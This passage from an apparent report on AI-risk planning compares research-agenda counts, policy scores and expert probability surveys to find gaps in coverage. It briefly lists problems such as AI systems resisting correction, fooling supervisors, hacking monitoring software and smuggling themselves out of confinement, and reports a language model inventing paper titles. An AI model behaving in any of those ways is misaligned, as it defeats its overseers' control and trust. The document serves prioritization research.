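The instructions also push the answers upward. Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. This let participants judge a measure without worrying about who would enforce it, but several said that the measures' effectiveness depended heavily on such "ifs". The effect is probably uneven, because assuming a competent regulator adds more to the score of a halt that someone has to order than to the score of a filter that a company already runs on its own model.

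The same general measures do well against bioweapons, discrimination and attacks on power grids, partly because an auditor can look for many dangers in one model and a whistleblower can report any of them. The pattern also comes partly from how the measures were selected. Uuk and colleagues chose the eight partly for strong agreement across all four risks, so a measure that was excellent against one risk and useless against the others was unlikely to make the list.

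The choice of measures had a similar effect. All 27 were things for AI companies to do, which left out measures that help against one risk in particular, such as vaccines, backup power stations and election law. Every expert also rated every risk, so most of the judgments about bioweapons came from people who specialize in something else. People who don't know a subject well may judge a measure by whether it sounds like good practice. Some participants asked for detailed scenarios, such as a state using AI to develop a new pathogen, which would have let them match measures to threats more exactly.

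Uuk and colleagues called for evidence on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes. The MIT inventory of December 2025 doesn't supply it, because it records which mitigations the documents propose, not how well they work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental evidence for filtering. It tested filters trained to block questions and answers about dangerous weapons. In an automated test with 10,000 prompts, attempts to get around the model's safeguards succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them. That is a large effect on one company's model, but it doesn't justify a 95% cut in route B, since an attacker could use a different model or methods the test left out.

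The survey is most useful to planners as a source of candidate columns and a record of what experts believed in 2024. None of its four risks is takeover by a misaligned system, so it provides no entries for the first row of the running example.

### Who fills in the cells

If one person scores the whole table, the scores will be consistent, but nobody else can tell which ones rest on evidence and which on the scorer's mood. With several scorers, a planner can at least measure how much they agree. Each should score the table before seeing anyone else's scores, and write a sentence or two of reasons for every cell that matters. The planner can then publish the reasons and the level of agreement along with the scores.

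A recent experiment suggests that researchers may agree very little. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers, in two pairs, scored each proposal alone, then discussed it with their partners and revised their scores. Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, the researchers in the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

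Even after discussion, the pairs agreed on only 49% of all judgments, though they agreed on 68% of those in which researchers said they were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues studied transcripts of the discussions to see why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about how the world works, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty.

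A planner can remove some of that last group by asking one question per cell. Different expectations about the world will remain, and the table should show them. A benchmark can drop the judgments people weren't sure of, as Baig and colleagues did, but a coverage matrix still needs entries in the corresponding cells. "Unknown" is a valid entry, and it's more informative than a middling grade the scorers chose just to end a disagreement.

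### Letting AI models score

Filling in 20 rows and 30 columns takes 600 judgments, which is a reason to consider using an AI model. Baig and colleagues tested how well models judge safety research. They kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion, and asked models which proposal in each pair the researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, got 60% right, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. Nearly all the others were close to chance, including some of the strongest at general tasks.

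Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Fable 5 already got 69% right on the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions.

The models made some mistakes that would also matter when scoring a coverage matrix. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even when instructed not to. A model scoring cells might likewise give an agenda a higher score just because it is described as addressing a route.

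With only 92 pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the human raters nor the models could form a considered opinion, because the raters had about ten minutes per proposal and the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The human figure of 77% applies to pairs that at least one researcher found clear-cut. On ordinary pairs, the researchers barely agreed with one another, so there may be no reliable expert answer for a model to match.

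Baig and colleagues point out that efforts to automate research have mostly focused on fields with clear measures of success, such as mathematics and software engineering. Most cells in a coverage matrix have no such measure, because nobody will observe how much an intervention reduced the chance of a takeover.

For now, it is sensible to use models to search for evidence, draft reasons and look for objections to the scores people have given, but their output needs checking. When the MIT group used models from 2025 to extract mitigations, the models missed some, merged others and occasionally made one up. Current models are better, but an invented source behind a cell is hard to notice once the table is finished, so a person should open every document that a score relies on.

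### Interventions that work through others

Some valuable interventions have nearly empty columns. The 2024 review of safety agendas, for example, marked tests of dangerous capabilities as solving no problems. Yet the experts in the 2024 survey ranked risk assessments and audits, which rely on such tests, near the top for every risk.

Both judgments are reasonable. The reviewers were asking what the tests would solve on their own, and finding that a model can help design a virus does not by itself stop the virus. The experts in the survey were instructed to assume a competent regulator. If that regulator blocks the model's release because of the test, the test has helped a great deal.

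Testing is an enabling intervention, meaning that it lowers risk mainly by making other interventions possible or more effective. Such interventions usually do little good unless someone acts on what they produce. This is true of a whistleblower's report and most of the 171 mitigations in MIT's transparency and accountability category, but not of air filters. The distinction isn't always sharp, since a company that expects an audit may behave better before the auditor arrives.

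A planner who deletes these columns because they're empty may drop work that several other interventions depend on. Giving testing full credit in every row is also wrong. If the column for "power to block dangerous models" already has a 20% reduction that assumes good tests, entering another 20% under testing counts the same benefit twice.

The simplest repair is to leave the intervention's cells blank and list the other interventions that need it at the head of its column. If two interventions are useless without each other, the planner can instead score them as a single column, such as "testing with the power to block release", and decide later how to divide the money between them. The note should also name anything the pair still lacks. More legal authority, for instance, would do little for regulators that can't yet test for the right risks.

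## Reading the gaps in published tables

Several groups have published tables of this kind. The most detailed technical one matches research agendas to problems in AI safety, and two policy projects score laws, company commitments and other documents by the risks they address. All of these tables have nearly empty rows. Some of these rows show where more work is needed, but others are sparse only because of what the scorers read or how they scored it.

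### Thirteen problems and 74 agendas

The table below shows how many research agendas the 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety counts for each of the thirteen obstacles on Davidad's list. Three concern a "pivotal process", a course of action drastic enough to end the danger from unsafe AI.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| 1. Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| 2. AI systems have reasons to resist correction | 6 |
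| 3. A pivotal process may itself require dangerous AI | 1 |
| 4. Goals learned in training go wrong in new situations | 29 |
| 5. Systems with different goals all have reasons to seek resources and survival | 8 |
| 6. A pivotal process may need plans too complex for people to understand | 0 |
| 7. A superintelligence can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| 8. A superintelligence can hack the software supervising it | 13 |
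| 9. People can't bargain as equals with a superintelligence | 3 |
| 10. Humanlike minds aren't necessarily safe | 3 |
| 11. Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| 12. A confined system might smuggle itself out | 8 |
| 13. A pivotal process should be fair and sane | 4 |

Problems 1, 4 and 7 have 79 of the 128 tags, or 62%. If the tags were spread evenly, any three problems would have 23%. These three problems are broad. A lot of research on how training shapes a model could count as work on goals that go wrong in new situations, while hardly any research counts as work on bargaining with a superintelligence unless it was meant to be.

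The tags are again best guesses. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, each tag means that an agenda would make an impact on the problem if it succeeded, not that it is likely to succeed. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, twice as long as the year before. They gathered more than 3,000 links, kept 700 or 800, and asked 50 researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best. They admit that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning things people can already write a paper about.

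The review's website still shows the 2025 edition, which covers work up to November 30, 2025. The counts are therefore a year old, and the reviewers say the field grows by around 20% a year.

### Agendas, papers and people

Counting agendas gives a project with three staff the same weight as one with two hundred. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety also lists papers for each of its 74 agendas and gives a rough number of full-time staff for most.

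| Agenda | Papers | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking models to see what they do) | 57 | 100+ |
| Sparse coding (splitting a model's activity into features people can interpret) | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering (working out which parts of a model compute what) | 33 | 100–200 |
| Control (getting useful work from models that may be hostile) | 22 | 5–50 |
| Safeguards that run alongside a model | 6 | 100+ |
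| The learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 6 | 3 |
| Scientist AI (powerful models that don't act as agents) | 2 | 1–10 |

A problem that three agendas address could have about ten people working on it or more than 300, depending on which three. Red-teaming, sparse coding, reverse engineering and capability tests account for 168 of the 772 papers listed, while the nine theory agendas and the six on groups of AI systems account for 127 combined.

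Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. The safeguards agenda and the learning-theoretic agenda have six papers each, but the safeguards agenda has over thirty times the staff. Engineers who build filters for a company's products may publish less. The paper lists also contain some mistakes. Someone from AE Studio, a company with an entry in the review, reported that the three titles listed there didn't belong to real papers, although the links worked. A language model had apparently made up the titles.

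*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found a similar concentration in a much larger count. It used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classified 2,182 as AI safety research. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72% of those. Only 28 papers were mainly about control, scheming and deception, tests of dangerous capabilities, or biological risks.

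Only two of the 28 conference papers Silva counted were about control, but the review found 22 papers on it in a single year. The review includes preprints and forum posts as well as conference papers, and Silva gives each paper only one main topic. The near-empty row for control therefore reflects where researchers publish more than how much they work on it.

A row can also be empty because of how a study defines its categories. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities, and only eight mention race at all. As Silva acknowledges, this is partly because the study's definitions put most work on social bias in language models under ethics. Silva therefore also checked how the abstracts of race-focused papers described the harm being studied. Only 3 of 254 used the vocabulary of safety, a result that doesn't depend on how the study classified the papers.

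### Four reasons a row can be empty

An empty row has at least four possible explanations, and only the first is a straightforward reason to spend money on it.

| Explanation | How to check | What to do if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| People could make progress, but nobody is trying | Ask for a concrete first project and someone able to do it | Consider funding it |
| Researchers think the problem is too hard | Find people who tried or considered it, and ask why they stopped | Pay for a small exploratory project, or wait |
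| Researchers think the danger is unlikely | Look for probability estimates and the assumptions behind them | Give the row less weight |
| Work outside the table handles it | Read the table's scope note and search what it leaves out | Add the missing columns |

It makes sense to do the last check first because it takes the least work. For the second, Shallow Review lists inactive agendas in a "graveyard", and their former researchers would be good people to call. The explanations can also reinforce one another. Funders may think a problem is hopeless because nobody has made progress on it, even though the lack of progress is due to a lack of funding.

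Two earlier surveys of research directions tried to record some of this information. ARCHES, a 2020 report, examined 29 directions for their possible benefit to human survival. For each one, it described a scenario in which the work would matter, examples of existing research and possible harmful side effects, but it didn't rank the directions. ARCHES called its own method of assessing impact very far from mature.

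*Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, which Hendrycks co-wrote in 2022, went further by rating each research area from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Automated moral philosophy, meaning AI systems that do original work in ethics, got three dots for importance, three for neglectedness because no one was working on it, and only one for tractability. These ratings show that the area is hard as well as neglected, which a blank row in a table of ticks would not. The post also records the objection that sufficiently intelligent systems will become expert philosophers anyway, in which case nobody needs to fund the area separately.

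Ratings like these go out of date. The same post gave honest AI the top neglectedness rating but said the rating would probably fall soon. By 2025, Shallow Review listed 11 papers on lie detectors for models and 13 on tests for deception, with between 40 and 130 people working on the two agendas.

### Problem 6 and problem 11

Problem 6 is the only row in the review with no agendas. It concerns plans that would be good enough to end the danger but too complicated for anyone to check.

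The neighboring rows are the first place to look. Debate has AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can find the flaws in work that people can't evaluate alone. Guaranteed-safe AI aims for outputs with quantitative guarantees that they meet a formal specification. Either might help someone decide whether to trust a very complicated plan. The reviewers could reasonably have tagged both agendas with problem 6, which would have given its row two entries without anyone changing what they work on.

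Another, simpler explanation for the zero is that many researchers may not believe anyone needs a pivotal process. The three problems that assume one (3, 6 and 13) have only five tags between them, as one would expect if most researchers rejected the assumption. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety says that the thirteen problems come from one view of the field.

The problem is also hard to study directly because no plan for ending AI risk exists yet. So the zero is weak evidence of neglect. A funder could test for neglect by asking people who work on debate what they would do differently if they had to check such a plan. If they describe a new project, the row may be neglected. If they would carry on as before, the row is probably a narrower version of problem 7, which already has 26 agendas.

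Problem 11, unsafe deployment by someone else, has only three agendas, mostly because the review's scope note excludes policy, strategy and most work on restraining AI capabilities. Those are the obvious tools against a race, since a company's alignment team can't do much about what another company releases.

A planner should therefore look at a table of policies before calling the row neglected. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 federal documents and found that 251 mention competitive dynamics, the danger that a race leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. Only three of the 24 risks they studied appear in more documents. Problem 11 is therefore getting attention, but only 41 of the 251 documents describe measures against it in any detail.

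### Twenty-one policies scored from 0 to 3

In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 policies and commitments against 29 risks, which makes 609 cells. These include the EU AI Act, the safety frameworks of several AI companies, and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risk. A document scores 0 if it doesn't mention the risk, 1 if it acknowledges the risk but does nothing about it, 2 if it contains specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body back them up.

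The average is 0.64. None of the eight domains into which Franklin groups the risks averages much above 1.

| Domain | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 |
| Governance and institutions | 0.85 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 |
| Long-term and existential | 0.67 |
| Information and knowledge | 0.62 |
| Operations and infrastructure | 0.48 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 |

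Franklin explains the pattern by arguing that governance depends on what institutions can already do, not on how big the risks are. AI companies already run safety tests and publish reports on their models, so policy writers can ask for those in documents about alignment. Nobody has a comparable process for dealing with job losses caused by AI, which would involve labor ministries, schools and welfare systems. This explanation is plausible, and it's a version of the second one, since the people writing policy avoid what they don't know how to do.

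But an average across policies can be a misleading measure of protection. If one strong law scored 3 on a risk and the other 20 documents ignored the risk, the average would be 0.14. The average would be 1.0 if all 21 documents mentioned the risk but did nothing about it, even though most people would prefer the strong law. For each row, a planner should check the highest score and whom that document binds before looking at the average.

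Franklin also reports the distribution of scores across the eight domains rather than the 29 risks. Of the 168 cells, 58% score 0, 30% score 1, 10% score 2 and 2% score 3. From these figures, the post claims that nearly nine in ten combinations of policy and risk involve silence or words with no force. If the domain scores are rounded averages, the claim probably overstates the gaps. A law that scores 2 for real requirements on one of a domain's three risks and 0 on the other two would average 0.67, which rounds to 1, the score for a bare mention.

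The post compares company frameworks with the EU AI Act. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models become, scores 2.3 on alignment and control and 2.3 on security and conflict. Franklin says Google DeepMind's framework matches these scores. The EU AI Act scores 1.3 and 0.5 in the same categories. But on economic and systemic risks, Anthropic's policy scores 0.3 and DeepMind's framework scores 0.0. Franklin argues that the companies do well on risks where safety also serves their business and leave out risks they contribute to, such as the concentration of the AI market.

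The 2.3 seems to conflict with Franklin's statement that no company framework scores 3 on any individual risk. An average above 2 requires at least one 3, so unless the domain scores aren't averages, either the 2.3 or the statement is wrong. The discrepancy matters because a 3 is supposed to mean that someone can enforce the rule. If a company's voluntary promises earned a few 3s, the gap between the companies and the EU is smaller than it looks.

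The comparison is also between rules for a whole market and promises by single companies. The EU AI Act applies to anyone who sells in Europe, while Anthropic's policy binds only Anthropic. A planner worried about problem 11 would probably prefer a rule that scores 1.3 and binds everybody to a policy that scores 2.3 and binds one firm.

A separate assessment of the company frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), shows that companies seldom explain their blank cells. Most track between two and four kinds of risk, chosen from cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an Emirati firm, score above 10% for documenting why they left others out. Cohere explicitly rejects radiological and nuclear risks and the risk that models will copy themselves. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, including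 that the harm be sudden or irreversible, but don't explain how the risks they omit fail to meet them. If companies gave a reason for each omission, outsiders could challenge that reason.

Eleven of the 29 risks score close to zero everywhere. Several have names that describe remedies instead of dangers, including "deceptive alignment monitoring", "crisis coordination mechanisms" and "macroprudential AI regulation". This makes a low score harder to interpret, because a policy could reduce the danger from deceptive models by keeping them away from critical systems and still score 0 on monitoring them.

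Franklin has published the scores with the supporting excerpts and reasoning, and invites people to challenge them, so problems like these are fairly easy to fix. The post also claims that new investment would bring the greatest return in the lowest-scoring domains, but that doesn't follow from the scores alone.

### A thousand documents read by a language model

The other policy table is much bigger, and a language model filled it in. The MIT group behind the AI Risk Repository worked with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research center that keeps an archive of AI laws, standards and similar documents. They wanted to know which of the repository's 24 risks each document covers.

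CSET reports that a pilot compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was chosen and then classified more than 950 documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), an April 2026 update, took the total past 1,000. Six documents and 24 risks give only 144 judgments per reviewer, which is a small test for a model that went on to make about 24,000. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation is still under way.

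More documents cover security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency than any other risks. The fewest documents cover the welfare and rights of AI systems, risks from interactions between AI systems, the devaluation of human effort, the centralization of power, and environmental harm.

Readers should ignore the high ranking of "governance failure". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model didn't interpret this category well enough to support the conclusion that it is among the most covered risks. The category is for documents that address how oversight might break down or fall behind, but a model can easily count one that only sets up oversight. The Initiative found that the model tends to overstate coverage more broadly whenever a document contains governance language.

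This bias makes the low counts more believable than the high ones. If a lenient scorer still finds hardly any documents about power centralization, there probably aren't many in the archive. Franklin's scoring, by contrast, was meant to undercount and gives aspirational language at most a 1. When a strict scorer and a lenient one both find little on a risk, the scoring probably doesn't explain the low counts.

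They could still share a blind spot because of what they read. The archive consists mostly of US government documents in English, the majority of them federal, and many are proposals that never became law. It also leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. For example, Hung and colleagues, who used the federal part of the archive, found that few of the AI documents mention finance, even though experts in a survey rated it extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. But finance is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the country, and banking law isn't in the archive, so the apparent gap may be much smaller in practice.

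Each document also counts once, so a major executive order adds as much to a row as a bill about training procurement staff.

### Gaps that appear in more than one table

The table below compares the results for the four routes in the running example and one other that comes up often. The routes match the sources' categories only loosely. The first column of figures comes from Shallow Review, the second from Franklin's closest domain, and the third from Hung and colleagues' 684 federal documents. The parentheses in the third column give the number of documents that describe measures in detail.

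| Route | Technical research | Policy score (0–3) | Federal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Takeover by misaligned AI | Nearly all of it | 1.04 | 38 (10) |
| B. Engineered pandemic | Mostly outside the scope | 0.73 | 112 (48) |
| C. Seizure of power by a small group | 4 agendas on fair processes | 0.85 | 21 (1) |
| D. Gradual loss of human influence | No matching problem | 0.30–0.35 | 64 (16) |
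| AI systems interacting badly | 2 agendas, 24 papers | No clear match | 9 (1) |

Route A looks neglected only in the federal documents, where fewer than 6% mention it. Researchers and companies give it more attention than any other route. The federal figure may be too low, since another 123 documents address dangerous capabilities, and rules for testing for those capabilities would also help against a misaligned system. A foundation choosing between routes shouldn't treat A as a gap, though someone who advises Congress might.

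Route B shows the reverse pattern. It hardly appears in the technical review because the reviewers left out misuse, and only one conference paper in Silva's count is mainly about biological risk. But in the federal documents, the category for cyberattacks and weapons is among the most likely to get detailed treatment. (The paper's appendix swaps the definitions of this category and the fraud category, so the figures for weapons could be 160 and 62 instead of 112 and 48.) The archive is missing vaccine programs and laboratory rules that don't mention AI, so the real coverage of route B is probably even better.

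The case for a gap at route C is stronger. Only one federal document deals with power centralization in detail, even though the model that classified the documents tended to overstate coverage. Franklin's 0.85 doesn't contradict this, because the domain combines the concentration of AI companies with other institutional problems, and the average may hide a low score. The fourth explanation still needs checking. Antitrust law, constitutional limits on the executive and rules on military command all restrict seizures of power without having to mention AI. A lawyer would need to determine whether those protections rely on a plotter needing many people's cooperation, since AI systems could remove that need.

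Route D also scores badly in both policy tables. Much of what might help is in labor law, education and welfare policy, which neither table covers. But it's also hard to say who would be responsible for a gradual loss of influence, and Hung and colleagues note that gaps tend to occur where harms are indirect or cumulative and responsibility is unclear. This suggests that the gap reflects both neglect and difficulty. A planner could find out fairly quickly whether a labor ministry has a plan by asking what it would do if AI systems took over most economic decisions.

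Harm from AI systems interacting with one another is perhaps the policy gap with the strongest evidence. Nine federal documents mention it, but only one goes into detail. Few of the frameworks behind the MIT repository include it, and Franklin says that autonomous agents don't fit neatly into any of the 29 risks. The usual objection to calling something a gap, that general law already covers it, is weaker here because the law on what agents can agree to and who pays for the harm they cause is undeveloped. Technical researchers have started on the problem, with 20 to 25 people working on the two agendas that address it most directly.

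AI welfare and rights come last in the MIT mapping, with no federal documents covering them. That isn't necessarily a gap in a coverage matrix, because mistreating AI systems doesn't obviously lead to the catastrophes in the other rows. A planner who considers the mistreatment itself a catastrophe would need to add a row for it.

Finally, governments may ignore some of these risks because they are unlikely. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that the 272 experts in the Saeri survey gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, under a definition broad enough to include large financial losses. If the experts are right, low probability can't explain most of the thin coverage. It could still explain the thinnest, because the experts put six risks at 10% or less, and those could include all five on the MIT group's list of the least covered. Before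 attributing a gap to low probability, a planner has to look up the estimate for that row.

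## Weighting routes by probability and severity

Before comparing gaps, a planner needs to work out how much risk remains in each row after the interventions have had their effect. A nearly empty row isn't always the best place to spend money, because the route may be unlikely and a fuller row may still have more risk left in it.

### What is left of each route

A route's remaining risk is its starting probability multiplied by the share that each intervention leaves:

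remaining risk = p × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − cₙ)

Here p is the probability of the route without any of the interventions in the table, and c₁ to cₙ are the cuts in its row. In the running example, the three cuts against takeover by misaligned AI multiply its 6% probability by 0.504, which leaves 3.02%.

| Route | Starting probability | Share left | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Takeover by misaligned AI | 6% | 0.504 | 3.02% |
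| B. Engineered pandemic | 3% | 0.45 | 1.35% |
| C. Seizure of power by a small group | 2% | 0.54 | 1.08% |
| D. Gradual loss of human influence | 1% | 0.80 | 0.80% |

Route A has the most ticks, and it still has almost four times as much remaining risk as D, the emptiest row. (A planner can't simply add the four figures to get a total, because one event may set off several routes.)

Multiplying the shares assumes that each intervention removes the same percentage whatever the others have done. If slowing the race mostly prevents the same takeovers as alignment research does, more than 3.02% is left.

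Most people who estimate the chance of an AI takeover assume that alignment research will continue, so their estimates already include its effect. If the 6% starting probability is such an estimate, applying the 30% cut for existing research would count that research twice. A planner who uses an estimate of this kind should treat it as the remaining risk and apply only the cuts from new projects.

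Every row also needs the same time horizon. A gradual loss of human influence might take decades, so it would look much less important over five years than over fifty.

### The emptiest row against the largest

Suppose a planner can afford only one of two new projects, which cost the same. The first would halve the remaining risk from route D, and the second would cut the remaining risk from route A by a fifth.

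| Project | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Halve what is left of D | 0.80 × 0.5 | 0.40 points |
| Cut what is left of A by a fifth | 3.02 × 0.2 | 0.60 points |

The project on A achieves half as much again, even though it makes a smaller dent in a row that already has three ticks.

The result depends heavily on D's starting probability. For each percentage point of that probability, the project on D gains 0.4 points, so it overtakes the project on A once D's probability exceeds about 1.5%. Hardly anyone could defend putting the chance of gradual disempowerment at 1% rather than 1.5%, so a planner with these figures should probably conclude that the two projects are close.

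This calculation treats every catastrophe as equally bad. The planner can account for differences in severity by multiplying each gain by a severity weight. If a gradual loss of influence were about one and a half times as bad as a takeover, the two projects would tie. But a gradual loss of influence could easily be less bad than a takeover, since a takeover might kill everyone, while people who had lost their influence might still live fairly well. Severity matters even more for route B, because many engineered pandemics would kill far less than the whole population. If the average catastrophe on route B were a tenth as bad as the average one on A, its remaining 1.35% would count as only 0.135%.

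### Is the least covered area the best investment?

Franklin scored 21 policies and concluded that the emptiest parts of the table represent "the highest marginal return on new governance investment". These are three domains covering economic and systemic risks, human and societal risks, and risks to operations and infrastructure.

The conclusion would follow if every route had the same weight and every new project removed the same share of its row's remaining risk for the same money. A project's gain would then depend only on how much risk remained in its row, and emptier rows would have more. These conditions don't hold in the running example, where the project on A does better even though D is the emptiest row.

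Franklin's table has no figures for how likely or severe the risks are, what a new policy would cost, or how much it would help. Its scores also can't be read as reductions in probability. For example, an average of 1.04 out of 3 for alignment and control doesn't mean policy has removed a third of that danger.

Some of Franklin's other findings count against the conclusion. The post says the emptiest domains need new kinds of governance, including mandatory reports on jobs lost to AI, rules that take effect when models reach a certain capability, and permanent bodies to monitor who controls AI infrastructure. Building these from nothing could be slow and expensive. Franklin also argues that the main shortage is in enforcement, which is rare in every domain. Adding audits and penalties to existing alignment rules might be cheaper than writing the first rules for a neglected area.

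Still, early work in an empty area can be very cheap. The first team to draft a reporting rule for job losses can pick the easiest useful part of the problem, while a new team in a crowded field has to choose from what others have left. Franklin similarly argues that pushing companies for stronger voluntary commitments has diminishing returns if the commitments always leave out the same risks. In the running example, the project on D would buy more risk reduction per dollar if it cost less than about two-thirds as much as the project on A. A funder could check whether such bargains exist by inviting proposals in a neglected area and a crowded one, then comparing their costs and likely effects.

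### What 272 experts expect by 2030

The Delphi survey from MIT is probably the best-known attempt to weight a long list of AI risks. Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. In a Delphi survey, participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

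For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm to show how likely each level was within five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organizations carry on as they are, without adding measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

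The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks that ranked highest on mean severity.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
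| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals show roughly how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts. They don't allow for the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group.

With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

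A large fall may mean that a risk is tractable, so that effort would reduce it a lot. It may also reflect a high starting point, since a risk that starts at 20% has more room to fall than one that starts at 8%, which can't fall by ten points. Saeri and colleagues give both explanations for the larger falls and add a third, that work on some of those risks may already be under way, but their survey can't distinguish between them.

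Dividing each fall by its starting figure gives a slightly better comparison. Competitive dynamics fell by about 58%, dangerous capabilities by 44%, weapons and cyberattacks by 43%, and power centralization by 39%. Power centralization started higher than competitive dynamics but fell less, so starting levels can't fully explain the differences. The experts may think that a race between developers is easier to restrain than a concentration of power. This is weak evidence, though, because the two risks had different raters and their intervals overlap a lot.

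These falls are closer to the combined effect of a whole row than to the effect in any one cell, so a planner shouldn't copy them into cells. The survey described pragmatic mitigations in a single sentence, and Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may have imagined different sets of policies. The falls are still a useful check on optimism, because a planner who estimates that a few cheap measures would remove 90% of a risk is expecting far more than this panel did.

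### How far to trust the survey

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2030, ranging from 0.01% to 0.35% according to Saeri and colleagues. The panel's figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range.

Different definitions of catastrophe probably explain much of the gap. One tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths rather than 1 million, and the survey also counted financial losses. Saeri and colleagues raised their planned financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. An expert could therefore expect AI to cause a catastrophe through cyberattacks without expecting anything close to human extinction.

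The choice of experts may explain some of the rest. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be unusually worried about it, and those who rated a risk had usually chosen to work on it. The panel's experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, and the risks that divided them included misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization.

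When Slattery (2026) announced the results in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the experts' probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would change little, the experts may have attributed dangers to AI that would exist without it. This matters when choosing interventions because safeguards on AI models can only remove the part of pandemic risk that AI adds, while vaccines and air filters also protect against the rest.

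### Power centralization and its 21 documents

The survey is more useful to planners when compared with counts of the government documents that mention each risk. The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of becoming catastrophic, and 251 of the 684 federal documents that Hung and colleagues examined mention it. They gave power centralization an 18.0% chance, but only 21 of the documents mention it and one covers it in detail. Power centralization is also among the five least covered risks in the larger archive that the MIT AI Risk Initiative mapped.

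These figures show that federal attention doesn't match the experts' ranking. They also weaken one explanation for the empty row, that informed people think the danger is unlikely, although officials may disagree with the panel.

But the 18% covers more than route C, the seizure of power by a small group. The survey's category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert might have been thinking of a few companies taking over several industries. That could count as a catastrophe because the threshold is so far below extinction. A coup by the owners of a powerful AI system would count too, but the survey doesn't show how much of the 18% it accounts for.

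The comparison also doesn't show whether new AI laws would help, and the document counts exclude general laws that limit the concentration of power. One survey participant called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, suggests that structural problems like this one may require competition policy and labor protections alongside technical safeguards. A planner could add those policies as columns and estimate how much each would reduce the risk.

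Hung and colleagues compared expert opinion with coverage more formally, by economic sector. For each risk, they scaled experts' ratings of a sector's vulnerability from 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. A sector with the top vulnerability rating that appears in 20% of the documents would have a mismatch of 0.8. Finance and insurance had the largest overall mismatch.

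They warn that vulnerability and document shares aren't in the same units, so the results can rank sectors but can't measure the size of a gap. An extremely vulnerable sector's mismatch would fall to zero only if every document on the risk mentioned that sector, which is unnecessary. Subtracting coverage scores from probabilities in a coverage matrix would have the same flaw. The remaining-risk formula avoids this flaw because each cut is a share of the probability it reduces.

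### Why multiplying grades fails

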